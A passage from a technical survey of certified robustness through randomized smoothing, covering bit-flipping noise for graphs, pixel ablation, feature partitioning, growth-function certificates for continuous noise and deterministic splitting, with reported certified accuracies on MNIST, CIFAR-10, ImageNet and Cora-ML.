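Raising p₋ from 0.6 to 0.8 improved both radii. Deleting more words helps against additions too, because an added word has no effect on the noisy copies where the noise deletes it.

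Lowering p₊ from 0.01 to zero raised the radius for deletions from 12.65 to 18.66 but cut the radius for additions from 4.94 to 2.14. The deletion thresholds barely depend on p₊, so the gain probably comes from higher vote shares on cleaner data. The loss comes from the proof, because noise that only deletes can never add a word to the clean input. A noisy copy of x′ could therefore also have come from x only if the noise removed every added word. With p₋ = 0.8, this happens with probability 0.8^(r_a), which is 0.512 for three additions and 0.41 for four, so no vote share can certify four additions.

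The gain from unequal flipping was smaller on images. When Bojchevski and colleagues lowered p₊ from 0.2 to 0.1 for black-and-white MNIST digits and kept p₋ at 0.2, they certified more images against deletions and about as many against additions.

Whether a deletion or an addition radius matters depends on which graph the defender certifies. If an attacker has already added edges to the graph that arrives, deleting those edges recovers the clean graph. A deletion radius large enough to cover those deletions then proves that the clean graph would have received the same answer. Bojchevski and colleagues use this argument to defend noise that only deletes edges, which also improved their deletion certificates for graph structure. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) also only removes edges at random, and reports much better results than with noise that flips present and absent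 edges with equal probability. But to predict from a clean test set how often attacks that add edges will fail, a researcher needs the addition radius, and therefore a substantial p₊.

A large p₊ can overwhelm the graph with random edges even when p₋ is chosen separately. In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.6 on Cora-ML, which adds about 560 random edges to each node. The share of edges that connect papers of the same class fell from 0.848 to 0.172. Certified accuracy was 14.0% at every radius tested, which suggests that the network gave almost every paper the same label.

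Before classifying each noisy graph, Lai and colleagues repaired it by removing edges between papers with dissimilar words and adding edges between papers with similar words. The repair step counts as part of the base classifier, so the certificate applies unchanged. With the best repair method, certified accuracy against 20 added edges rose to 71.2%.

However, this guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot change the words. The repaired graphs also connected papers of the same class more often than the original graph did (0.924 against 0.848), so the network mostly used edges inferred from the words. A classifier that ignored the edges would have an unlimited radius against edge changes.

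### Certifying graph and attributes together

An attacker may change both citations and words. Bojchevski and colleagues give the bits for each their own flip probabilities and their own pair of budgets, then combine the regions. If the two sets of bits were joined into one input, they would have to share flip probabilities and budgets.

Because the two noises are independent, each region for the graph can pair with each region for the attributes. The probability of a pair is the product of the two probabilities, and its likelihood ratio is the product of the two ratios. The number of regions is

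(r_a + r_d + 1 for the graph) × (r_a + r_d + 1 for the attributes).

Even with all four budgets at 100, there are only 40,401 regions. The combined ratio no longer depends on a single count, so the algorithm has to sort the regions again.

In the experiment, p₊ was 0.00002 for both edges and words, and p₋ was 0.4 for edges and 0.6 for words. At these settings, certifying one deleted edge requires a vote share of 0.80, and certifying one deleted word requires 0.70. An attack that deletes one of each gives four regions and requires a vote share of 0.88. The experiment certified slightly fewer changes of each kind than when the attacker could alter only edges or only words, and additions were especially hard to certify.

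The method extends to any number of groups with separate budgets, but each new group multiplies the number of regions. One of the groups can be continuous, as in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. If the attacker changes the continuous part, its Gaussian ratio varies smoothly, so the worst-case classifier can match the vote share exactly without splitting a region.

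### What independence does not give

Cancellation gives the bound for one set of attacked coordinates. A regional certificate must cover every set the attacker might choose, which requires symmetry as well as independence. If each of a paper's 2,879 word bits had its own flip probability, the unchanged bits would still cancel, but the bound would depend on which bits the attacker picked. There are more than 10¹⁵ ways to pick five, so the defender would need a further argument to identify the worst choice. Bojchevski and colleagues avoid this problem by making the flip probability depend only on whether a bit is one or zero, so all attacks with the same numbers of additions and deletions have the same bound.

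The noise at a coordinate must also depend only on that coordinate's own value. If a defender set p₊ according to the number of edges in the input graph, adding one edge would change the noise on every pair of nodes, and no terms would cancel in the likelihood ratio. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) analyse this problem in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* for Gaussian noise whose standard deviation varies with the input. Each coordinate then gives a little evidence about which standard deviation produced it, and this evidence adds up over the many coordinates of a large image.

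Súkeník and colleagues show that with a vote share of 0.999 on ImageNet, no certificate is possible if the noise at x′ is less than 99.4% as large as the noise at x, however close the two inputs are. For the much smaller MNIST images, the limit is 90.8%. The permitted difference shrinks roughly as 1/√d, so the certificate again depends on the dimension d, which cancellation had removed.

Discarding some of the votes creates a similar difficulty. Lai and colleagues also propose a filter that drops low-confidence predictions and certifies the leading class's share of the remaining votes. But the fraction of copies that pass the filter can differ between x and x′, and the proof requires the class's share of the unfiltered distribution. If only a tenth of the copies pass and 90% of those are assigned to one class, that share is just 9%.

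Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, tested the image version of this filter, which uses Gaussian noise. Among 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output, they confirmed 12 label changes inside the claimed radii. On CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 0.5, the claimed certified accuracy with the filter was 60.1%. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives a valid certificate for the same classifier, and this lowered certified accuracy to 32.0%, below the 39.2% for ordinary smoothing. The graph version puts the filtered share into the discrete certificate in the same way, so its filtered results are not valid certificates either.

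The factorization fails when the noise in one coordinate depends on the noise in others. For example, the 2023 paper *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* uses the sparsity-aware flips as the lower level of a two-level scheme and derives separate certificates for the combination. The factorization also fails for noise that keeps a fixed number of coordinates and hides the rest, because keeping one coordinate makes the others less likely to be kept.

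## Hiding coordinates instead of randomizing them

Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation makes each noisy copy of an image by keeping k of its d pixels, chosen at random without replacement, and replacing the rest with a symbol that means "missing". The base classifier learns to recognize images from the pixels that remain. Because the number of kept pixels is fixed, the noise is not independent across pixels, but its certificate is the easiest to prove. An attacker's changes have no effect on a copy that hides all of them, and if k is small, most copies hide them all.

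### Counting the copies an attacker can reach

Suppose an image has five pixels and each copy shows two of them, which gives ten possible copies. An attacker who changes the first pixel affects only the four copies that show it. The other six are the same for x and x′, so the base classifier gives the same answers on them, and so no class's vote share can change by more than 0.4.

The general proof follows the same steps. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, and suppose the attacker has changed r pixels. Of the C(d, k) possible sets of visible pixels, C(d − r, k) avoid all the changed ones. For those sets, the copies of x and x′ are identical and so are the votes. The remaining sets have a total probability of

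Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

Samples that reveal a changed coordinate contribute between 0 and Δ to a class's vote share at both x and x′. The two vote shares therefore differ by at most Δ, and the answer is stable if p > 0.5 + Δ.

For MNIST, d is 784, and Levine and Feizi's preferred setting is k = 45. With eight changed pixels, the probability that a copy hides them all is

739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.622.

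Δ is then about 0.378, so the vote share must exceed 0.878. At 12 changed pixels, Δ exceeds one half, so this setting cannot certify more than 11 changed pixels, even if every copy gets the same label. Lee and colleagues' noise has no such limit in theory, because every noisy copy could have come from either input.

Hiding each pixel independently gives almost the same result. If each pixel is hidden with probability 739/784, all eight changed pixels are hidden with probability (739/784)⁸ ≈ 0.623, and Δ is 0.377 instead of 0.378. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) uses this version to hide nodes in a graph and proves that its Δ is below Levine and Feizi's. Its Δ is smaller because the factors in the product stay constant instead of shrinking slightly, as they do when k is fixed. A fixed k also doesn't suit inputs of varying length, so *RS-Del*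 (2023) scales the number of visible elements with the length of the sequence.

### Results on images

Levine and Feizi report the median certified radius, which is the largest number of changed pixels at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. For each dataset, the table shows a setting with the highest median.

| Dataset | Visible pixels | Accuracy with ablation | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median radius in pixels |
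|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 |

The drop in accuracy is small for MNIST and about 15 percentage points for the other two datasets. Some of the drop on CIFAR-10 comes from overfitting. With 75 visible pixels, the base classifier was right on 99.3% of ablated training images but only 74.1% of ablated test images. This surprised Levine and Feizi, since training hardly ever repeats the same ablated image.

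The best k balances accuracy against the vote share needed for certification. On MNIST with k = 10, certifying against a one-pixel change requires a vote share of only 0.513, but fewer than half of the images reach it, so the median radius is 0. With k = 100, accuracy rises to 98.8%, but certifying against five changed pixels requires a share of 0.9955, and the median radius is 4.

On ImageNet, the median of 16 pixels includes the 39% of images for which the method did not certify the correct class. Among the rest, the median was 33 pixels. With k = 1,000, the method can certify at most 34 pixels, whatever the vote share.

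Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise attack, which needs only the model's outputs. The median attack had to change 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence and 9 for an ordinary network. They used only 275 images, because each query required 10,000 runs of the base classifier. They counted making the classifier abstain as a success, so 31 is a cautious figure, but a stronger attack might need fewer pixels. For the median image, the smallest successful attack therefore changes more than 8 pixels and probably no more than about 31.

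### Comparing ablation with random replacement

Lee and colleagues' medians are 4 on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, compared with 8 and 16 for Levine and Feizi's ablation. Levine and Feizi's medians did not change when they repeated their certification with Lee and colleagues' sample size and confidence level. Neither comparison is exact, though. Lee and colleagues converted MNIST to black and white and chose α to suit the Gaussian baseline, while Levine and Feizi used greyscale images and tuned k for their own method. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues also counted channels, while Levine and Feizi counted whole pixels.

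*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) puts the ImageNet results in the same unit by counting three certified channels as one certified pixel. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for each number of changed pixels. The Gaussian and random-replacement rows use the best noise level for each column, while the ablation row uses k = 1,000 throughout.

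| Method | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.6 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Random replacement | 33.8 | 19.6 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Ablation | 60.2 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 58.6 |

Some of this gap comes from the choice of unit. Lee and colleagues randomize each channel separately, so their certificate has to cover any three channels in the image to cover one pixel. If a fifth of the values survive, the certificate requires a vote share of 0.979. Ablation hides or shows all three channels of a pixel together, and requires only 0.70 with a fifth of the pixels visible. Randomly replacing whole pixels, treating each of the 16.8 million colours as a category, would also require about 0.70.

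### Knowing which values are real

When a coordinate can take many values, the two methods have almost the same thresholds. Random replacement then hardly ever produces the attacker's value by chance. A noisy copy that shows the clean value at an attacked coordinate almost certainly came from x. A copy that shows some third value at every attacked coordinate is equally likely under both inputs, just like an ablated copy that hides them all. As the number of possible values grows, the threshold for r changes approaches

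0.5 + 1 − (1 − α)^r,

which is exactly the threshold for independent ablation that keeps each coordinate with probability α. For one changed coordinate and α = 0.1, the limit is 0.600. With the 256 values of a colour channel, Lee and colleagues' threshold is 0.596, so their proof is, if anything, slightly more favourable.

The advantage of ablation must therefore come from higher vote shares. Every visible value in an ablated image is genuine, so the base classifier does not have to infer which values are noise, as it does after random replacement.

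A base classifier could always discard this knowledge by filling each gap with a random value. If it picks from all 256 values, including the original one, it recreates Lee and colleagues' noise exactly, with α slightly above the share of visible values. For α = 0.1, that share is 9.65%, and the ablation threshold for one changed value is again 0.596. At this threshold, ablation can match any vote share possible with random replacement, and a network that uses the "missing" symbols can do better.

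Levine and Feizi compare the two methods by mutual information, the average number of bits that a noisy copy reveals about the original. Ablation can certify one colour value at a vote share of 0.596 while leaving 14,521 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph visible. Each visible value provides 8 bits, for a total of 116,168. Random replacement with α = 0.1 leaves slightly more original values in place, about 15,053, but reveals only 50,590 bits. The calculation assumes that all values are independent and equally likely. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can often identify a random value from its surroundings, and the true difference may be smaller.

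This argument doesn't explain the result on MNIST. For black-and-white pixels under the same assumptions, random flipping with α = 0.8 reveals about 218 bits per image, while 45 visible pixels reveal 45 bits. Ablation does better there despite providing less information, because its thresholds at these settings are much lower. For four changed pixels, ablation requires a vote share of 0.711, compared with 0.9928 for flipping.

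To mark missing pixels, Levine and Feizi double the number of channels. A grey level s becomes the pair (s, 1 − s), and a missing pixel becomes (0, 0), which no grey level can produce. They also tried filling the gaps with the average grey of the training images. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median radius from 8 to 7. Few MNIST pixels are that shade of grey, so the network could still distinguish the missing ones.

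*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* keeps such a marker but adds noise to the selected pixels instead of erasing them. An extra channel marks the noisy pixels for the base classifier. Noisy copies of x and x′ can then coincide only if every changed pixel was selected, and an existing certificate for the added noise can be applied to those copies to complete the proof. This helps against an attacker who can change a few pixels by a limited amount, since erasing the selected pixels would destroy more information than necessary.

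### Whether ablation gives up tightness

Bojchevski and colleagues write that ablation certificates "sacrifice tightness to gain computational efficiency". Lee and colleagues' greedy rule can check this. With ablation there are only three constant-ratio regions:

| Noisy copies | Probability under x | Probability under x′ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a changed pixel with its clean value | Δ | 0 | Infinite |
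| Hide every changed pixel | 1 − Δ | 1 − Δ | 1 |
| Show a changed pixel with the attacker's value | 0 | Δ | 0 |

The lowest possible vote share at x′ is exactly p − Δ, or zero if p is smaller than Δ. This result has the same form as the one for uniform noise, which produced the same three ratios. Levine and Feizi's short counting argument already gives this tight bound.

Jia and colleagues prove this formally. They also note that for a deterministic base classifier, every vote share is a multiple of 1/C(d, k). This allows rounding in the defender's favour, but the gain is negligible because C(784, 45) is about 4 × 10⁷³. They extend the certificate to top-k predictions, where k is now the number of labels and a prediction counts as correct if the true label is among the k most common answers. For more than one label, their radius is "almost tight", meaning that no proof can improve it by more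 than one pixel without further assumptions about the base classifier. On ImageNet, 69.2% of images provably keep the true label in the top three when an attacker changes five pixels.

Even PixelDP's condition is tight for this noise. Ablation is (ε, δ)-differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = Δ, so the condition becomes p > q + 2Δ, where q is the runner-up's share. In the worst case, an attacker can lower the leader's share by Δ and raise the runner-up's by Δ at the same time, because the copies that show a changed pixel can all vote for the leader at x and for the runner-up at x′.

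Bojchevski and colleagues are still right in one sense. Suppose a base classifier receives binary inputs with 60% of the bits visible and fills the gaps at random, so that it sees each bit correctly with probability 0.8. The ablation proof can't certify anything for this classifier, because Δ is 0.6 for even one changed bit. Lee and colleagues' proof certifies the same classifier against one changed bit if its vote share exceeds 0.875. The ablation bound is tight over all classifiers that see the "missing" symbols, but it can be very loose for one that ignores them. The difference is small with 256 possible values. When a fifth of the values survive, certifying three changes requires a vote share of 0.982 under the ablation proof and 0.979 under Lee and colleagues'.

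In an experiment on Cora-ML, Bojchevski and colleagues found almost no difference between ablation and random flipping. For ablation, they kept a fifth of the word attributes visible, which limits the certificate to three changes however good the classifier is.

A certificate can be conservative even when its bound is tight, because the condition p > 0.5 + Δ ignores how the other votes are divided. When Jia and colleagues estimated the runner-up's share separately, certified accuracy against five changed pixels rose from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet and from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10.

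Estimating the votes by sampling also weakens the certificate, but for some attacks the defender can count them exactly. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) considers an attacker who may change only one small square of the image. The defender can then show the base classifier one block of columns at a time, and there are few enough blocks to try them all. For 5-by-5 patches, trying every block instead of sampling blocks at random raised certified accuracy by about 6 percentage points on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. If the attacker can change scattered pixels, there are far too many sets of visible pixels to try them all.

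The largest loss in the certificate probably comes from using only the base classifier's vote share. The certificate must therefore allow for a classifier that changes its answer whenever a copy shows even one changed pixel. With 45 visible pixels and eight changed ones, about four in five of the affected copies show a single changed pixel and 44 unchanged ones. A real network will often still classify these copies correctly, which would help explain why the Pointwise attack needed 31 pixels.

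### Fixed groups of pixels

A defender can divide the pixels into fixed groups and train a separate model on each, instead of sampling sets of visible pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, call this feature partition aggregation. Every pixel belongs to exactly one group, so changing it can affect only one model's vote. Each changed vote reduces the leading class's margin over the runner-up by at most two, so the certified radius is half that margin, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. If 60 models vote for the leading class and 33 for the runner-up, 13 changed pixels can at worst make the count 47 to 46. The guarantee is deterministic because there is no sampling and each model always gives the same output for the same input.

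For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd assign every T-th pixel to the same group, where T is the number of models, so each model receives pixels from across the image. On CIFAR-10, this gave certified accuracy up to 15.6 percentage points higher than random groups did. They also add a run-off between the two leading classes, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. This uses votes that would otherwise go to classes with no chance of winning.

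They compare their method with Jia and colleagues' version of ablation, tuning each method for the highest median radius:

| | CIFAR-10, partition | CIFAR-10, ablation | MNIST, partition | MNIST, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median radius in pixels | 13 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Accuracy at that setting | 62.4% | 64.7% | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy with a median radius of 10 | 75.0% | 64.7% | 96.1% | 93.1% |
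| Seconds to certify one image | 0.0073 | 5.4 | 0.0029 | 0.68 |

These results depend on the run-off. With simple voting, the partition medians were 11 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST, and the MNIST median was below ablation's.

The partition method's bound is no tighter than ablation's. With 115 models on CIFAR-10, each model receives about nine pixels, and 13 changed pixels can affect at most 13/115, or 11.3%, of the votes. Ablation with nine visible pixels has a Δ of 10.8% for the same attack. The partition method's advantage must therefore come from something other than the bound. It has no sampling error, and each of its models can specialize in the same few pixels of every image, while an ablation network must handle any combination of pixels.

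Partitioning also protects against changes to the training data. If an attacker controls one sensor in a network, every training example and every new input may contain a false value for that sensor's feature. Only one model uses that feature, so the attack can change at most one vote and counts as a single feature change. Ablation gives no guarantee against this attack, because its one network trains on all the features.

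On two tabular datasets, one for predicting temperatures and one for predicting house prices, the partition method had median radii of 4 and 3 features, and ablation had 1 on both. Partitioning allows any kind of model, so Hammoudeh and Lowd used boosted decision trees, while ablation was limited to linear models. The partition method still had larger medians when they restricted it to linear models too.

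The main drawback is training time. On a single machine, the partition models for CIFAR-10 and MNIST took about ten times as long to train as one ablation network, although they can all train in parallel. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test ImageNet, noting that certified defences against altered training data generally avoid it because of the computation training requires.

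## Yang et al.'s methods for additive continuous noise

Lee and colleagues, and later Levine and Feizi, chose noise to suit one kind of attack and then proved a certificate for it. Yang and colleagues looked for methods that work for many kinds of noise and several attack distances, and asked which noise is best for each distance. Their noise is continuous and additive, meaning that the defender draws a random vector from a fixed continuous distribution and adds it to the input.

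### The growth function

With additive noise, changing the input from x to x + v shifts the distribution of noisy copies by v without changing its shape. The certificate therefore depends on v and not on x itself.

Yang and colleagues follow the votes that the leading class doesn't get. At x, the noisy copies with those votes fill a region of probability 1 − p. The growth function gives the largest probability that such a region can have after the shift:

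G(s, v) = the highest probability, under noise shifted by v, of any region that has probability s under the original noise.

After a perturbation v, the leading class still has at least 1 − G(1 − p, v) of the vote. This is the greedy rule's bound ρ(p), computed by bounding the other classes' combined share. The prediction is stable if G(1 − p, v) is below one half for every v in the threat model.

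As before, the worst region contains the points where the shifted density is highest relative to the original one. Its boundary is flat for Gaussian noise, but for other noise the boundary can have a complicated shape in thousands of dimensions, and the region's probability is then hard to compute directly. The two methods below avoid this difficulty.

### The level set method

A level set contains all the noise vectors with the same density. For Gaussian noise, the level sets are spheres around the origin. The level set method divides the worst-case region into the pieces that lie on each level set, measures each piece, and adds up the measurements.

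Suppose the density depends only on the l2 length of the noise vector and falls as the length grows. All vectors of length a form a sphere, and the noise is equally likely to land anywhere on it. After the shift, the density at a point depends only on its distance from the new centre. The worst-case region therefore contains the part of the sphere nearest the new centre, which is a cap. A standard formula gives the fraction of a sphere that a cap covers, so the only integral left is over a.

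To certify attacks of length r, the algorithm adjusts the threshold on the density ratio until the region has probability one half after the shift. The region's probability before the shift is then the largest losing share that is still safe. Repeating this for many lengths gives a lookup table similar to Lee and colleagues' table of thresholds.

The result is as tight as the Neyman-Pearson lemma allows. But the method needs highly symmetric level sets, such as concentric spheres or cubes, and a known worst direction of attack. Without a known worst direction, checking one direction gives only an upper limit on the radius, because another direction may give a smaller one.

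### The differential method

The differential method treats an attack as a long series of tiny steps. Let M(s) be the fastest rate at which a region of probability s can grow, per unit of attack distance. At worst, the losing share starts at 1 − p and grows at this maximum rate all the way. The distance it needs to reach one half is

R = ∫ ds / M(s), with s running from 1 − p to 1/2,

and no shorter attack can change the answer.

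Laplace noise of scale b is the simplest case. A tiny step along one coordinate raises the density by a fraction 1/b per unit of distance on half the distribution and lowers it on the other half. A losing share s of up to one half can lie entirely in the half where the density rises, so M(s) = s/b. The integral is b · ln(1/(2(1 − p))), the same radius as the one-sided privacy bound.

In general, the greedy rule gives M(s). It builds the worst region by adding noise vectors in decreasing order of the percentage by which a tiny step raises the density there, until the region's probability is s. Only the corners of the set of allowed steps need checking, because no other direction gives faster growth. For l1 attacks, the corners are the 2d steps that move a single coordinate up or down.

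The differential method can underestimate the true radius because it allows the worst-case region to change at every step, while a real classifier has one fixed region. But it often gives a simple formula, and it covers mismatched pairs of noise and attack, such as Laplace noise against l-infinity attacks. Yang and colleagues compared it with the exact method on noise whose density falls exponentially with l2 length. The differential radius was very slightly smaller than the exact one in 2 and 4 dimensions, and indistinguishable from it in 32 and 1,024 dimensions.

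Their worked example is an l1 attack on noise with density proportional to e^(−m/λ), where m is the largest absolute value among the noise vector's d coordinates. The level sets are cubes. If the attacker moves the first coordinate slightly, m changes only when that coordinate is the largest one, which has probability 1/d. In half of those cases the density rises at a rate of 1/λ, and in the other half it falls. The worst region takes all the vectors where the density rises, with total probability 1/(2d), and fills up with vectors where nothing changes. So M(s) = 1/(2dλ) for every s from 1/(2d) to 1/2, and

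R = 2dλ · (p − 1/2).

The formula holds for vote shares up to 1 − 1/(2d), which is 0.9998 for CIFAR-10. Above that, the radius includes a logarithm.

The factor d in this radius comes from how the example measures noise. For a fixed λ, the standard deviation σ of each coordinate also grows with d and is close to dλ/√3. In terms of σ, the radius is about 3.46σ · (p − 1/2), or 1.39σ at p = 0.9. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation gives almost the same radius.

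### Independent noise and the l1 radius

The method gives one formula for independent noise when every coordinate has the same symmetric density and the logarithm of that density is concave. Such a density has a single peak, and its tails fall at least exponentially. Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise all meet these conditions.

Take a small step along the first coordinate. Because the log-density is concave, the density rises by the largest percentage where the first coordinate of the noise is largest. The worst region of probability s is therefore everything beyond some cutoff c in that coordinate. When the attack moves by a tiny amount dc, the region gains a thin slice with probability equal to the density at c times dc. The growth rate M(s) is thus the density at c. Raising s by ds also moves the cutoff by ds divided by that density, so the integral of ds/M(s) is just the distance the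 cutoff travels. It starts where the upper tail has probability 1 − p and ends at the median, which is zero. Hence

R = F⁻¹(p),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse distribution function of one coordinate of the noise. In other words, the l1 radius is the value that a single noise coordinate stays below with probability p. The dimension drops out. The radius is also tight, because a base classifier that only checks whether the first coordinate is above a cutoff reaches a tie at exactly this distance.

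The formula gives a radius of γ(2p − 1) for uniform noise, σ · Φ⁻¹(p) for Gaussian noise and b · ln(1/(2(1 − p))) for Laplace noise, matching the radii that researchers had derived separately.

(A uniform density jumps at its edges, so it has no slope there. Yang and colleagues extend the differential method to such densities with some extra mathematics.)

The table compares the radii when every coordinate of the noise has variance 1.

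| Vote share | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.09 | 4.39 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius up to a vote share of about 0.93, and Laplace noise gives the largest for shares near 1. When the vote share p is just above one half, the radius is about (p − 1/2) divided by the noise density at zero, so a lower peak gives a larger radius. The uniform density has the lowest possible peak for a given variance. At high shares the tails matter more, and uniform noise has none, so its radius can never exceed γ.

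The formula alone therefore can't determine the best noise, because the ranking depends on p. The value of p depends on how well a network can classify images under each kind of noise, which we can only learn by experiment.

### Wulff crystals

Yang and colleagues have a further result for inputs whose vote share is just above one half. Suppose the noise is uniform over some shape of volume 1. When the attacker shifts the shape, the volume that no longer overlaps with the original is the most that any vote share can change. For a small shift of a convex shape, this volume is the length of the shift times the area of the shadow the shape would cast if lit along the direction of the shift. The best shape minimizes the largest shadow over all directions the attacker might choose.

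An l1 attacker does most damage by moving a single coordinate, so only shadows along the axes matter, and cubes are the best shape against l1 attacks because their shadows are the smallest. In two dimensions, a square of area 1 has a shadow of length 1 along either axis, compared with 1.13 for a disc of the same area and 1.41 for a diamond with its corners on the axes. The differences grow with the dimension. For shapes of volume 1 in very many dimensions, the shadow is 1 for the cube, about 1.65 for the ball and about 2.72 for the many-dimensional version of the diamond.

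Yang and colleagues proved that, in general, the best noise shape is a Wulff crystal. George Wulff described this shape in 1901 as the one a crystal takes to minimize its surface energy for a given volume. For noise, the attacker's extreme directions determine the energy of each face. The Wulff crystal for l2 attacks is a ball. For l-infinity attacks it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three. It has no simple description in higher dimensions, but a ball comes very close to it when the dimension is large.

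The result extends from uniform noise to densities with many level sets. Among all reasonable symmetric densities whose level sets enclose the same volumes, the one with level sets shaped like the Wulff crystal has the lowest growth rate at s = 1/2. This guarantees the largest radius only for inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right by a small margin. The comparison also fixes the volumes, whereas experimenters usually fix the variance.

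### Results for l1 attacks

To test the prediction about cubes, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with many kinds of noise. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9% confidence. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, using the best noise level at each l1 radius. The previous best results came from Laplace noise.

| Dataset and noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
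|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70 | 60 | 47 | 39 | 28 |

Stability training adds a penalty when the network's output on a noisy image differs from its output on the clean one. The first two rows for each dataset use ordinary training with noise, so they give the fairest comparison. Uniform noise was better at every radius, leading by nine percentage points at radius 1.0 on ImageNet. Other noise with cubic level sets matched uniform noise after tuning but did not beat it, while noise with other level sets did worse. Against l2 attacks, several kinds of noise with spherical level sets performed about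 as well as Gaussian noise. Against l-infinity attacks, noise with spherical level sets did better than noise with cubic ones, as the theory predicts for high dimensions.

The gain comes partly from the larger certified radius at a given vote share, but much of it seems to come from higher vote shares. On CIFAR-10, a simple fully connected network was equally accurate under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise of the same variance. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was more accurate under uniform noise, and the gap was larger for the Wide ResNet.

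Yang and colleagues investigated this by multiplying either the images or the noise by a fixed rotation matrix, which mixes all the pixel values. Uniform noise's advantage shrank when they rotated the images and disappeared when they rotated the noise. It may have disappeared because each rotated noise value is a sum of thousands of independent ones, which makes it almost Gaussian whatever the original noise was. They concluded that the network architecture, the images and the noise interact, so a noise distribution has to suit the network as well as the proof.

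### Deterministic smoothing for l1

Yang and colleagues' theory compares only additive noise. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) got better results with noise that is not additive and, unusually, not independent.

Their splitting noise works on values between 0 and 1. For each coordinate, draw a random cut point between 0 and 2γ, where γ is at least one half. If the cut falls between 0 and 1, it divides that range into two intervals, and the noisy value is the midpoint of the interval that contains the original value. If the cut falls above 1, the noisy value is simply 0.5 and reveals nothing. (A similar scheme with several cuts covers smaller γ.)

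When an attacker changes a value from 0.3 to 0.5, the noisy value changes only if the cut falls between them, which has probability 0.2/(2γ). For an attack of l1 size r on any number of coordinates, the chance that at least one cut falls in a changed interval is at most the sum of the separate chances, r/(2γ), so no vote share can change by more than that. Independent uniform noise has the same limit, so it gives the same certified radius for a given vote share.

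The cuts don't have to be independent, because the probability of a union of events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Levine and Feizi draw one random number and derive all the cuts from it, adding a fixed offset for each coordinate and wrapping round at 2γ. Image values come in steps of 1/255, so there are about 2γ × 255 cases. The defender can run the network on all of them and compute the vote shares exactly, without sampling and with no failure probability. At the highest noise level Levine and Feizi tested, this takes about 3,100 runs instead of 100,000. It took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.44 seconds for sampled uniform noise.

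This shortcut doesn't work for additive uniform noise, as Levine and Feizi show with a two-coordinate example. In it, γ is 0.5, and the same random number is added to both coordinates. The base classifier returns "A" if the first noisy coordinate exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The noise leaves the difference between the coordinates unchanged, so it doesn't affect the answer. The difference is 0.6 at (0.8, 0.2), where "A" gets every vote, and 0.2 at (0.6, 0.4), where "A" gets none. These inputs are only 0.4 apart in l1 distance, and the certificate for independent noise would have limited the change in vote share to 0.4.

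The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. For uniform noise, Levine and Feizi retrained Yang and colleagues' models themselves.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 70.5 | 58.4 | 43.2 | 26.0 | 17.1 |
| Uniform noise with stability training | 71.1 | 60.4 | 47.1 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
| Deterministic splitting | 72.3 | 63.1 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 33.6 |
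| Deterministic splitting with stability training | 71.2 | 61.0 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 36.5 |

The choice of fixed offsets hardly mattered. Across three random seeds, the best results at each radius differed by at most 0.65 percentage points. On ImageNet, splitting also beat uniform noise at all three noise levels tested.

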